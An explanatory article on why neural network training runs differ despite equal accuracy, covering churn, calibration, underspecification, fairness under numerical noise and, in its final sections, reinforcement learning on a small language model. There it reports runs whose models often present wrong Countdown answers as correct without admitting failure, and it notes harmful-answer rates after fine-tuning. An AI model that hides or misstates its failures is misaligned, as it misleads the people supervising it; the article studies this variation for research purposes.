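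This argument is weaker where noise has less effect than the seed. In the experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, noise alone caused less than half of the full churn, so the noise-only runs retained some similarity from their shared start. An image that models from different seeds get wrong half the time might be misclassified in nearly every run from one particular seed. Runs from that seed could still be independent of each other, but with different values of pᵢ.

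### From churn to the spread of accuracy

Independence implies a specific relation between churn and the spread of accuracy, which allows a more direct check. The calculation needs only Jordan's independence result and Summers and Dinneen's published figures, though neither paper includes it.

In a single run, the error on image i is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The error rate on the test set is the average of n such values. If they are independent, their variances add, and

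test-set variance = (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Now take two separate runs. The first gets image i right and the second gets it wrong with probability (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ. The opposite case is equally likely, so exactly one of them is right with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Let R be the average of this over all the images, that is, the rate of disagreements in which one model is right and the other wrong:

R = (1/n) Σ 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

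Substituting this into the first equation gives

test-set variance = R / 2n

Churn also includes images on which the two models give different wrong answers, so R is never larger than churn. The standard deviation of accuracy should therefore be at most √(churn / 2n).

For Summers and Dinneen's main network, with churn of 10.6% after a one-bit change and n = 10,000, the limit is √(0.106 / 20,000), or 0.23 percentage points. They measured 0.21 points after the one-bit change and 0.22 under cuDNN noise, where churn was 10.5%. If both models were wrong in one out of seven disagreements, as in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' seed experiments on CIFAR-10, the prediction falls to 0.21 points, which is even closer to the measurements.

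The same check works for their other networks, again with a one-bit change standing in for natural noise:

| Network and data | Churn | Limit if errors are independent (points) | Measured standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 6.5% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ShuffleNetv2 (half capacity), CIFAR-10 | 8.3% | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.30% | 0.039 | 0.035 |
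| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.6% | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-6, CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The ShuffleNet exceeds its limit by less than the measurement error. The ImageNet figure is well below its limit, partly because with a thousand classes, two models often make different mistakes on the same image. Only the ResNet-6 clearly exceeds its limit. Its errors must tend to occur together, and the excess implies that its true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of at least 0.26 points. In this very small network, changing one bit of one weight affects the overall quality of the trained model.

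Accuracy is a poor guide to churn because of the square root in the formula. If exactly one of two models is right on 900 images, and each model is equally likely to be the right one on any of them, the typical net advantage is about √900, or 30 images. With four times as many such images, the net advantage would only double. Summers and Dinneen found the same pattern when they averaged the predictions of 20 models from different seeds. Churn between two such averages was 2.0%, about a fifth of the 10.7% for single models, but the standard deviation of accuracy only fell from 0.26 to 0.11 points.

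### Calibration and the amount of disagreement

Independence explains why accuracy varies little between runs at a given level of churn, but it doesn't explain the level of churn itself. Jordan connects the level of churn to class-wise calibration, a property of a whole collection of runs rather than of any single model. If the collection is calibrated, then 30% of the images that 30% of the runs label "cat" are cats, and the same holds for every other class and percentage.

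The consequences are easiest to see with two classes, positive and negative. Consider all the inputs that a fraction q of the runs label positive. By calibration, a fraction q of these inputs are truly positive, and on those a fraction 1 − q of the runs are wrong. The remaining 1 − q of the inputs are truly negative, and on those a fraction q of the runs are wrong. The error rate for the group is therefore

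q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Two runs picked at random also disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), since one must choose positive and the other negative. So the disagreement rate equals the error rate. The variance of the error on each input is q(1 − q), exactly half of that, and if the distribution-wise variance is negligible,

test-set variance ≈ error / 2n

This matches the formula with R, because with two classes every disagreement has one model right and one wrong.

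Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, which he made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. The predicted and measured standard deviations agreed with an R² of 0.996. For k classes, he proved only a lower bound on the variance, error/(nk). For his 64-epoch models, this bound gives a standard deviation of 0.075 percentage points, half the measured value.

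If a training procedure makes errors and its runs are calibrated, those runs have to disagree. Reducing the disagreement without reducing the errors must therefore make calibration worse. For example, when Jordan (2024) averaged each model's predictions over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of every image, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 0.157 to 0.128 points. Accuracy improved from 93.25% to 94.01%, but the calibration error rose from 0.031 to 0.053.

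### Disagreement as an estimate of error

A given error rate allows a wide range of churn, but experiments before Jordan's work found that models disagree about as often as they are wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) observed this in models trained on separate datasets, and *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that it roughly holds even if both models see the same data and only the seed differs.

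In one experiment, researchers trained 100 ResNet-18s on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When only the initial weights varied, the models were wrong on 33.7% of the test images and disagreed on 30.7%. When only the data order varied, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. Across the researchers' image datasets, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. A developer might therefore be able to estimate a model's error without labelling any test data, by training it twice and measuring how often the two versions disagree.

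Jiang and colleagues proved that class-wise calibration implies the equality, using the argument above for two classes and a longer one for more. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives the same equality from a more general theory of how bias and variance relate in deep networks. The equality holds only on average over the inputs. On some images the models disagree more than they err, while on others they all make the same mistake, and these differences cancel out in the average.

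Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theorem is almost trivial. The disagreement rate is the error rate that the collection of runs would have if its own predictions were the truth, so assuming calibration comes close to assuming the conclusion. They also consider the method circular, because checking that the runs are calibrated on new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly.

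Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration can be assumed. Using 25 models trained on CIFAR-10, they measured calibration error at different levels of disagreement. Calibration error grew with disagreement, even on ordinary test images, so the theoretical guarantee is weakest where people would most want to use it. However, the gap between disagreement and error levelled off. As Kirsch and Gal acknowledge, disagreement estimates error better in practice than the theory can explain.

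Jiang and colleagues added a caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of this criticism. They concede that needing labels to verify calibration would defeat the purpose of a method meant to work without them, but maintain that calibration seems safe to assume when the test and training data come from the same distribution. They also admit they cannot explain why a single pair of runs gives such a good estimate, since the theorem is about the average over many pairs.

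Numerical noise is a good test of that defence, because the theorem requires the runs to be calibrated but allows any source of randomness. Summers and Dinneen's results fit the theorem, since churn under noise alone was close to their models' 10% error rate. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiments, churn matched the error rate of about 8% when everything varied, as the theorem predicts, but it was only 3.7% when the runs differed only in noise. Using that lower figure to estimate the error rate would understate it by more than half. The test images were ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so unfamiliar data cannot be the cause.

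Language models fine-tuned with different seeds can make mostly the same mistakes. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on 13 tasks with five seeds each. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the models were wrong on 15.0% of the questions but disagreed on only 5.2%. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that, with two classes, the fraction of inputs that both models get wrong is the error minus half the disagreement. Here that is 12.3%, so the models share most of their mistakes. A plausible reason is that they all start from the same pretrained weights, though faulty labels would have the same effect.

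### Harmless to whom?

Jordan's 2023 paper was first titled *Calibrated chaos: Variance between runs of neural network training is harmless and inevitable*. "Harmless" is well supported as a claim about average quality. For a standard, fully converged image classifier, one run is about as good as another on new data, so a developer gains nothing by searching for a better seed.

Individual answers can change often even when accuracy is stable. Image 776 was classified correctly by 36.2% of the models, so if a developer retrains a model with a new seed, the probability that the answer for this image changes between right and wrong is 2 × 0.362 × 0.638, or 46%. For image 796 it is 48%. If someone's medical scan were this sensitive to the seed, whether they got a correct result would depend largely on chance, and the accuracy figure would not show this.

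A defender of Jordan's title could fairly reply that these are hard cases. A single model that always gave the same answer on them would not necessarily be right more often, and its consistency might hide how uncertain the answer is. Even so, the person doesn't have to accept the result of one arbitrary run. A developer who trains several models can send the inputs they disagree on to a human, or can average the predictions. Either method can shield users from much of the variation that is inevitable between single calibrated runs.

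The right remedy depends on the cause of the churn, though. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) examines models trained on different samples of the data, which is a larger change than a new seed or numerical noise. Bagging, which averages models trained on resampled versions of the data, consistently reduced this kind of churn, while averaging models that differed only in their seeds did not.

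Even when a user's label stays the same, the model's confidence in it may change. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small networks with different seeds to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. They compared each network with the average of the others, using the margin between the two class scores as well as the final label. Two networks had similar accuracy and similar churn relative to that average, but one produced many more uncertain predictions. If a system refers low-confidence cases to a doctor, two such networks would refer different numbers of patients.

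### When the average moves too

Jordan found some trainings in which the runs really do differ in quality, apart from the case of shifted data. The clearest is BERT-large, an older language model that is known for unstable fine-tuning. He fine-tuned it 1,000 times with different seeds to recognize whether two sentences mean the same thing, and did the same with its smaller sibling, BERT-base:

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated distribution-wise standard deviation (points) |
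|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For BERT-base, most of the variation is again due to chance, because the test set has only 1,725 examples. The 15% of seeds that scored best on separate validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For BERT-large, nearly all of the variation reflects real differences between the trained models, and accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between runs. Choosing the best of many runs, as Dodge and colleagues recommended in 2020, does work for BERT-large. Other researchers have suggested that raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training, and training for longer, can reduce the instability.

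A badly chosen learning rate can have a milder version of the same effect. When Jordan doubled the rate in his CIFAR-10 training from its best value of 0.5 to 1.0, the standard deviation of test-set accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but his estimate of the distribution-wise variance rose fivefold. A slightly wider spread of test scores can therefore be a sign that some runs are producing worse models.

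More recent language models can also vary in their average behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how often models gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on ordinary data, with five seeds per setting. The largest gap was in a small Llama model, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. The seed may not account for the whole gap, because some of the paper's measurements include randomness from sampling the answers.

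## Divergence on unfamiliar data and in small groups

Models that are equally accurate on ordinary test data can differ in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Jordan tested this by scoring the 1,000 ResNet-18s he had trained on ImageNet with different seeds on the ordinary test images and four other collections. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs intended to match the original ones. The other three contain shifted data, meaning data from a different distribution than the training data. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings, ImageNet-R includes many drawings, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. For each collection, he estimated the distribution-wise standard deviation of accuracy, which excludes variation caused by the test set's finite size.

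| Test data | Distribution-wise standard deviation (points) | Average gap between two runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test images | 0.034 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 | 0.08 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 | 0.29 |

The last column follows from the middle one if accuracy is normally distributed. On ordinary images, it hardly matters which run a developer keeps. On sketches, a set of 50 runs will usually include two that differ by more than one point, though any two particular runs have only about a 0.6% chance of differing by that much. These differences are modest, but a larger test set would not remove them.

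Runs that do well on one kind of shifted data do not tend to do well on another. Accuracy on ImageNet-R and accuracy on sketches were weakly correlated (R² = 0.14), probably because both collections contain drawings. For every other pair of collections, R² was below 0.01, so the ordinary test score barely predicts which run will be more accurate on sketches.

Jordan does not know why the variance rises on shifted data, but he points to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), who studied logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. In this model, each training step changes the weights by a multiple of the training inputs. If a feature is always zero in the training data, its weight keeps its random initial value, which affects the model's answer only on inputs where the feature is not zero.

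### When the training data leave the answer open

The general name for this problem is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The procedure selects models only by that score, so arbitrary details such as the seed decide which one it returns.

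Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β (S/N) I − I/D

where β is the transmission rate, D the average duration of an infection, and S/N the fraction of the population that is still susceptible. Early on, almost everybody is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

The early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D but not β and D separately. Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 per day. An infection with β = 0.3 that lasts ten days and one with β = 0.7 that lasts two days both fit the data. But the same equations predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and less than 5% in the second. If a program fits β and D by gradient descent, the forecast depends on the starting value of D.

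Developers can tell underspecification apart from a more familiar problem, in which the training data lead a model to rely on the wrong feature, by training several times and checking whether the copies fail in the same way. If doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they consider cancerous, an accurate model will learn to look for ink, and every retrained copy will have the same defect. Underspecification produces defects that vary from copy to copy.

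### Stress tests on retrained models

D'Amour and colleagues did this for a range of applications, always varying the seed. They first confirmed that the retrained models performed about equally well on ordinary test data, then gave them stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs to probe a particular behaviour. For images, they trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet from scratch. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection.

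| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary images | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Standard deviation, ordinary images (points) | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Standard deviation, heavily pixelated images (points) | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation, images with altered contrast (points) | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Standard deviation, ObjectNet (points) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Churn, ordinary images | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Churn, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

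Churn is higher on ObjectNet mostly because the images are harder. ResNet-50 gets 74% of them wrong, compared with 24% of the ordinary images. On both sets, churn is about two thirds of the error rate for ResNet-50 and about half for BiT. High churn on a hard test does not by itself mean that some runs are better than others.

D'Amour and colleagues compared the observed spread in accuracy with the spread expected if errors were distributed among the models at random. On ordinary images, the spread was consistent with chance (p = 0.20 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT). On ObjectNet, it was larger than chance would readily produce (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001, respectively). This agrees with Jordan's result from a different calculation on a different network.

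They found a similar pattern in a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times with different seeds and compared two of the copies in detail. The two copies' confidence scores were about equally reliable on images from the four camera types in the training data, but clearly differed in reliability on images from a fifth type that was new to both.

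The widest range comes from an earlier experiment in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs shared the pretrained weights and differed only in the data order and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. Their accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of runs disagreed on 6.9% of the examples on average.

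McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model can do well on the training data by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" would then imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. On related pairs whose first sentence contains an extra phrase such as "by the manager", it ranged from 4% to 76%. The training data evidently did not determine how much a model would rely on the shortcut.

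But the runs were reasonably consistent on five of the test's six broad categories of unfamiliar sentences. Within the sixth, every model did very badly on passive sentences, with a maximum accuracy of 4%. A developer who looks only at the variation between runs would miss a failure that all the runs share.

D'Amour and colleagues later repeated the experiment with five copies of BERT-large that they had pretrained from different seeds, fine-tuning each copy 20 times. The stress-test scores depended on both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, as did the models' reliance on social stereotypes. On a sentence-similarity task, the correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while ordinary performance stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

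### Runs that learn different rules

More recent experiments have found even sharper divisions than those in BERT between runs with different seeds. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), small networks learned to classify strings of parentheses from training data that fit two rules. One rule requires the parentheses to be properly nested, and the other only requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The string ")(" satisfies the second rule but not the first. On a test made entirely of such strings, a network that has learned the nesting rule scores 100% and one that has learned the counting rule scores 0%.

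When training runs fall into two distinct groups, their average result is typical of neither. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested whether networks trained to add numbers could add longer ones. Some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. As the networks became larger, mean accuracy across runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A developer who trains one network of each size might conclude that the ability appears abruptly at a certain size, when only the probability of success has changed.

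Such splits seem most common when the rule is barely learnable. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) trained small generative models on data that follow a hidden rule. When the rule was easier, all the seeds learned it at about the same time. When the rule was harder and data were limited, two of three runs of one model type learned it, while the third increasingly memorized training examples instead. Three runs per setting are too few to estimate how often this happens.

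Training runs that start from a pretrained model can still diverge. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 700 examples and found that some seeds did well while others collapsed, one to a score of 0.9%. The experiment used three to six seeds per condition and a single, narrow set of topics, so it shows that collapse can occur but doesn't establish how common it is.

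Even on ordinary data, runs can differ in properties other than accuracy, such as certified robustness. This is the fraction of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the input alters the label. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) repeated the lucky-seed test for certified robustness, comparing each model's results on two test sets. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was at least 0.966, so the lucky seeds really had produced more robust models. For images of frost on Mars, it was as low as 0.31. The finding that seeds are almost equally good therefore applies to accuracy and may not hold for other properties.

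### Small groups under numerical noise

None of the results so far isolates numerical noise. The closest direct evidence comes from Zhuang and colleagues, whose comparison of numerical noise with deliberate randomness also covered small groups. They tested deliberate randomness alone by switching the training framework, TensorFlow, to deterministic routines, and numerical noise alone by fixing the seed and leaving the fast routines on. A control removed both sources of variation. They trained ten models per condition, except on ImageNet, where they trained five.

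On ImageNet, the noise-only runs had high churn but nearly the same accuracy, averaging 76.60% with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, noise alone gave a standard deviation in accuracy of between 0.17 and 0.28 points on three types of GPU. Tensor Cores, GPU matrix units that resemble the deterministic circuits of a TPU, did not remove the noise, apparently because the GPU still uses its ordinary cores for some of the work. When the seeds varied, the TPU had less churn than the GPUs but about the same spread in accuracy, so the reduction in noise could be seen only by comparing individual predictions.

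Zhuang and colleagues also conclude that randomness in training disproportionately harms under-represented groups. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognize an attribute in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and measured the false negative rate, which is the share of images with the attribute that the model misses. Few of the men in the collection have the attribute. When training runs differed only in numerical noise, the rate varied 3.6 times as much for men as for the whole test set.

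A small group would produce larger swings even if noise affected every image equally. When errors are independent, the standard deviation of an error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. If the test set has the same proportions as the training set, the group sizes that they publish predict how much larger each group's swings should be:

| Group | Training images with the attribute | Standard deviation of false negative rate, noise only (points) | Relative to all images | Expected from group size alone |
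|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,267 | 0.445 | 1 | 1 |
| Male | 1,387 | 1.610 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Female | 22,880 | 0.399 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Young | 20,230 | 0.566 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Old | 4,037 | 0.939 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Group size alone is enough to explain the pattern. The groups could still differ moderately in how much they are affected, because ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter, but these data do not establish such a difference. Much the same applies to the paper's results for single classes. The least stable CIFAR-10 class varied four times as much as overall accuracy, and the least stable CIFAR-100 class 23 times as much. Each class has a tenth of the test images in CIFAR-10 and a hundredth in CIFAR-100, so an average class would normally vary about 3 and 10 times as much as overall accuracy, respectively. The least stable of a hundred classes, measured with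 ten runs, will naturally lie well above that average.

Nelaturu, Ravichandran and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning*, offer a reason to expect a real effect. They kept the seed, data order and augmentation fixed and changed only the type of GPU. On a collection of faces, accuracy for the largest ethnic group stayed fairly stable while accuracy for the smaller ones moved considerably. Their explanation starts from a bound on how much the loss of group a can change between GPUs:

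change ≤ ‖gₐ‖ρ + ½λₐρ² + smaller terms

Here ρ is the largest weight distance between the model trained on a reference GPU and the models trained on the other GPUs. The vector gₐ is the gradient of the group's loss at the end of training, and λₐ is the largest curvature of that loss. Since ρ is the same for every group, any difference in the bound between groups comes from gₐ and λₐ.

For two groups, the effect of size on the gradient takes one line to derive. At a minimum of the total loss the combined gradient is zero, and each group contributes in proportion to its number of examples n:

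nₐgₐ + n_b g_b = 0

A group with a tenth as many examples must therefore have a gradient ten times as large, so a small weight change along that gradient changes the group's loss ten times as much. The curvature term is larger for groups whose members are close to the decision boundary, where the model is least certain.

The two-group argument is sound, but its extension to several groups assumes that every pair of gradients points in broadly the same direction. That is impossible at an exact minimum, because the gradients have to cancel. The objection about sample size also applies to the measurements, since a group with few training images probably has few test images. However, Nelaturu and colleagues did find unequal effects on CIFAR-10, where all the classes are the same size, which suggests that the effects there come from the difficulty of the classes rather than their size.

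One way to tell a real difference between groups from sampling error is to apply Jordan's estimate of distribution-wise variance to each group separately. Another is the shuffling test that D'Amour and colleagues used on ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions, fine-tuned with different seeds. Accuracy varied more between copies on some skin types than it did overall. They shuffled the skin-type labels to create random groups of the same sizes, then checked how often accuracy varied as much in these as in the real groups. For three of the four skin types they tested, sampling error could easily explain the variation. For the fourth, which had 798 images, the p-value was 0.03. At least one of four independent tests would reach that level by chance about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence, and they call the result exploratory.

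Sampling error can still have consequences if somebody makes a decision based on one test. Qian, Pham and colleagues repeated training runs with identical data, software, hardware and seeds, so that only numerical noise differed. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* they report that measures of fairness between groups varied by up to 12.6%. A poster by Qian (2022) gives an example in which one run scored 17.9% on a measure of unequal treatment and its repeat scored 20.4%. Under the 20% limit used in a US court case, the first model would pass and the second would fail. A single test set cannot show whether the two models would treat the wider population differently. Qian, Pham and colleagues also tested methods for reducing bias, and in about a third of these experiments (53 of 154) the method made the fairness score less stable.

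### How far the seed results carry over

The experiments on shifted data all changed the seed, so their results apply to repeat runs with the same seed only by inference. As noted earlier, noise can cause nearly as much churn as a new seed in long training from random weights. If two runs diverge so much that sharing a starting point no longer makes them agree more often, they should also differ on sketches about as much as two runs with different seeds.

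This is plausible, but it rests on churn measured on ordinary data, and underspecification means that models can agree on ordinary data and still differ elsewhere. Logistic regression again provides a counterexample. The weight of a feature that never appears in training keeps its initial value, so when the feature appears later, two runs with the same seed agree, while runs with different seeds do not. A deep network could retain similar traces of its initial weights that show only on shifted data. Weight decay would gradually erase many of these traces, but none of these experiments tested for them.

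The argument is weaker still for short fine-tuning, because small disturbances need time to grow. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned for only three epochs, and each run used different initial classifier weights and a different data order, both far larger changes than rounding. Noise alone might produce the same 0% to 66% range, or all repeats of one seed might still rely on the same shortcut.

Runs also diverge less when they start from a strongly pretrained model. Even with different seeds, BiT had less than half the churn of ResNet-50 on ordinary images. However, its accuracy varied more than twice as much when the contrast was altered, so low churn on ordinary data does not reliably indicate stability on other data. Noise also has less effect on simple tasks, as Summers and Dinneen found with handwritten digits.

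Initial weights may have a lasting influence in language models too. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained seven extra copies of a small language model and found that new initial weights changed the test loss considerably, while other randomness during training had little effect. If a different data order barely changes the loss, rounding probably changes it even less. This was a small personal experiment that measured only the average loss, so copies with similar losses may still have differed on individual predictions.

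Where runs split into groups that generalize differently, the effect of noise should depend on how close a run is to the boundary between groups. A seed far from the boundary on the nesting-rule side will probably lead to that rule in every repeat, while a seed near the boundary could lead to either outcome. An experiment could measure this by training several times from each of several seeds and comparing the spread of results within each seed to the spread between seeds. D'Amour and colleagues applied the same design to pretrained models instead of seeds, fine-tuning each of five models 20 times. On most of their language stress tests, the five groups differed by more than the variation within them would explain, so the choice of pretrained model still affected the results after fine-tuning.

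## Reinforcement learning on language models: the same score, different conduct

Feng and colleagues trained a small language model with reinforcement learning in runs that differed only in rounding. In this kind of training, a model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The trained models solved between 32.7% and 46.3% of the problems, but the share of their failures that they admitted ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. Unlike the tests on shifted data, this experiment isolates numerical noise. It also measures a behaviour that matters to anyone supervising a model, because a wrong answer does less harm if the model admits it is wrong.

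### Countdown and the disclosure rate

The task, Countdown, is an arithmetic puzzle. The model receives four numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. For 2, 3, 5 and 8 with the target 21, one solution is 3 × 8 − 5 + 2. A program can check any answer, so there is no doubt about which attempts failed.

Feng and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 865 correct solutions and 135 failed searches that ended with an accurate report of failure. Then came 300 steps of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method of reinforcement learning. At each step the model writes eight responses to each of four puzzles, and response i receives the credit

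A(i) = r(i) − r̄

where r(i) is its reward and r̄ is the average reward of the eight responses to that puzzle. The update makes every token of a response more likely if its credit is positive and less likely if it is negative. The reward is outcome-only: it depends on whether the answer is right, and admitting failure earns nothing.

After training, the model answers 20 fixed puzzles 24 times each. The disclosure rate is the share of failed responses that admit the failure, excluding those that hit the length limit. An automatic detector identifies admissions by searching for phrases such as "unable to find" and "no exact". The other failures either stop at a wrong answer without comment or present it as correct. Feng and colleagues chose puzzles on which the starting model had failed and admitted it, but that choice does not explain the differences between runs, because disclosure varied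 just as much across seeds on 80 other puzzles.

### Six splits of the same batch

A GPU may not have enough memory to process all 32 responses at once, so training programs often split the batch into micro-batches and add up their gradients. In exact arithmetic, the split would make no difference. Feng and colleagues tried six splits, keeping the seed, puzzle order and batch of 32 responses fixed.

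| Responses per micro-batch | Micro-batches | Failures admitted | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 18.6% | 46.3% |
| 2 | 16 | 51.9% | 35.4% |
| 4 | 8 | 83.6% | 43.5% |
| 8 | 4 | 78.7% | 41.2% |
| 16 | 2 | 84.8% | 36.5% |
| 32 | 1 | 64.4% | 32.7% |

To ensure that the split changed only the rounding, they gave every response the same weight in the total and kept dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, inactive. In a test starting from identical weights, changing the split altered a single update by about 2%. That is far more than one rounding error, but the Adam optimizer rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which can magnify small errors. Repeats of one configuration were bit-exact, so run-to-run noise does not explain the differences between the rows.

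Changing the GPU had a similar effect. Disclosure was 78.7% on an NVIDIA B200 and 20.4% on an H200, at similar solve rates.

For comparison, Feng and colleagues trained 20 models with different seeds and a single execution configuration. Disclosure ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, and the solve rate from 34.0% to 49.0%. Six splits covered as wide a range as 20 seeds, even though a larger sample normally has a wider range. Average disclosure was also close, at 64% for the splits and 63% for the seeds.

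The standard deviation of disclosure was 18.5 percentage points across the seeds and, calculated from the six published values, 25 points across the splits. But six runs give only a rough estimate. If disclosure is normally distributed, the true standard deviation across splits could be anywhere from about 16 to 62 points, and leaving out the lowest run reduces the estimate to 14. The experiment is good evidence that rounding alone can change disclosure about as much as a new seed, but it is too small to establish which has the larger effect.

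A developer watching the training logs could easily miss these differences. Feng and colleagues recorded how often the model gave up during training, and runs can have fairly similar curves on this measure even when their disclosure rates on the test puzzles end up far apart. The two measures use different puzzles, and the training rate is calculated over all responses instead of only the failures.

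### How a rounding error changes the training text

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the examples it trains on, so a rounding difference that slightly changes the weights can also change what the model trains on next. In supervised training, the examples are fixed, so the rounding difference changes only the weights.

Two runs that start with the same weights and use the same random numbers but different splits produce identical responses at the first step, because the split affects only the update. Rounding then gives the two runs different gradient sums, so their updated weights no longer match. At the second step, the two models assign slightly different probabilities to each possible next token.

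A common way to choose a token is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the candidates in proportion to their probabilities, then see where a random number falls. Suppose a token occupies the interval from 0 to 0.6000 in run A and from 0 to 0.6001 in run B. If the random number is 0.60005, run B picks that token and run A picks another. With two candidates, a small change Δz in the difference between their scores (the numbers that the model converts into probabilities) changes the probability p by

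Δp ≈ p(1 − p) Δz

The effect is largest when the candidates are about equally likely and almost vanishes when one candidate is nearly certain. Each draw has a chance of about Δp of giving a different token. If 32 responses average 300 tokens each, a step involves nearly 10,000 draws, so an average Δp of 0.0001 would change about one token per step.

Shifts of this size are realistic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) repeated the same calculations 50 times with several language models. About 90% of token probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, but roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Tiny errors can also grow considerably within a single response. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026), Zhu, Xin and colleagues changed one input value in a larger model by a single rounding unit. The resulting differences in the probabilities of later tokens were 69% to 91% as large as the usual differences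 between the program that generates the text and the one that trains on it.

One different token can change the rest of the response and turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and three of the eight responses to a puzzle are right. The right ones get a credit of 1 − 3/8 = 0.625 and the wrong ones −0.375. If one right answer becomes wrong, the credits become 0.75 and −0.25, so a single token has changed the credit of all eight responses. The runs then train on different text, a much larger difference than rounding, and each update affects the text generated in the next step.

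The replay checks by Feng and colleagues support this sequence. When they changed the split, the first responses were identical and the training records diverged later. When they changed the type of GPU, the text already differed at the first step, because generating it involved different rounding. They do not report when the first token changed, or how much of the divergence comes from changed text and how much from the ordinary growth of small gaps between weights. Training a second run on the first run's recorded responses could separate the two.

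The loop explains how runs drift apart, but not why their disclosure differs so much. One possible reason is that a failed response gets negative credit whenever another response to the same puzzle succeeds, and this penalty also applies to its admission of failure. This happened in all 517 groups that Feng and colleagues examined. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from the penalty raised disclosure by 19 points. In larger experiments with up to 20 pairs, shielding had no reliable effect on average disclosure or its spread. Removing the negative credit for failures altogether did not reduce the spread either, and it lowered the solve rate by about 6 points.

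### Restarting from the middle of a run

Runs can diverge even when they share the first half of their training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150, including the optimizer and the random number generators, and continued it ten times. The puzzles came in the same order each time, and only the random numbers for choosing tokens changed. By step 300, disclosure ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%, and the solve rate on a separate test ranged from 46% to 72%.

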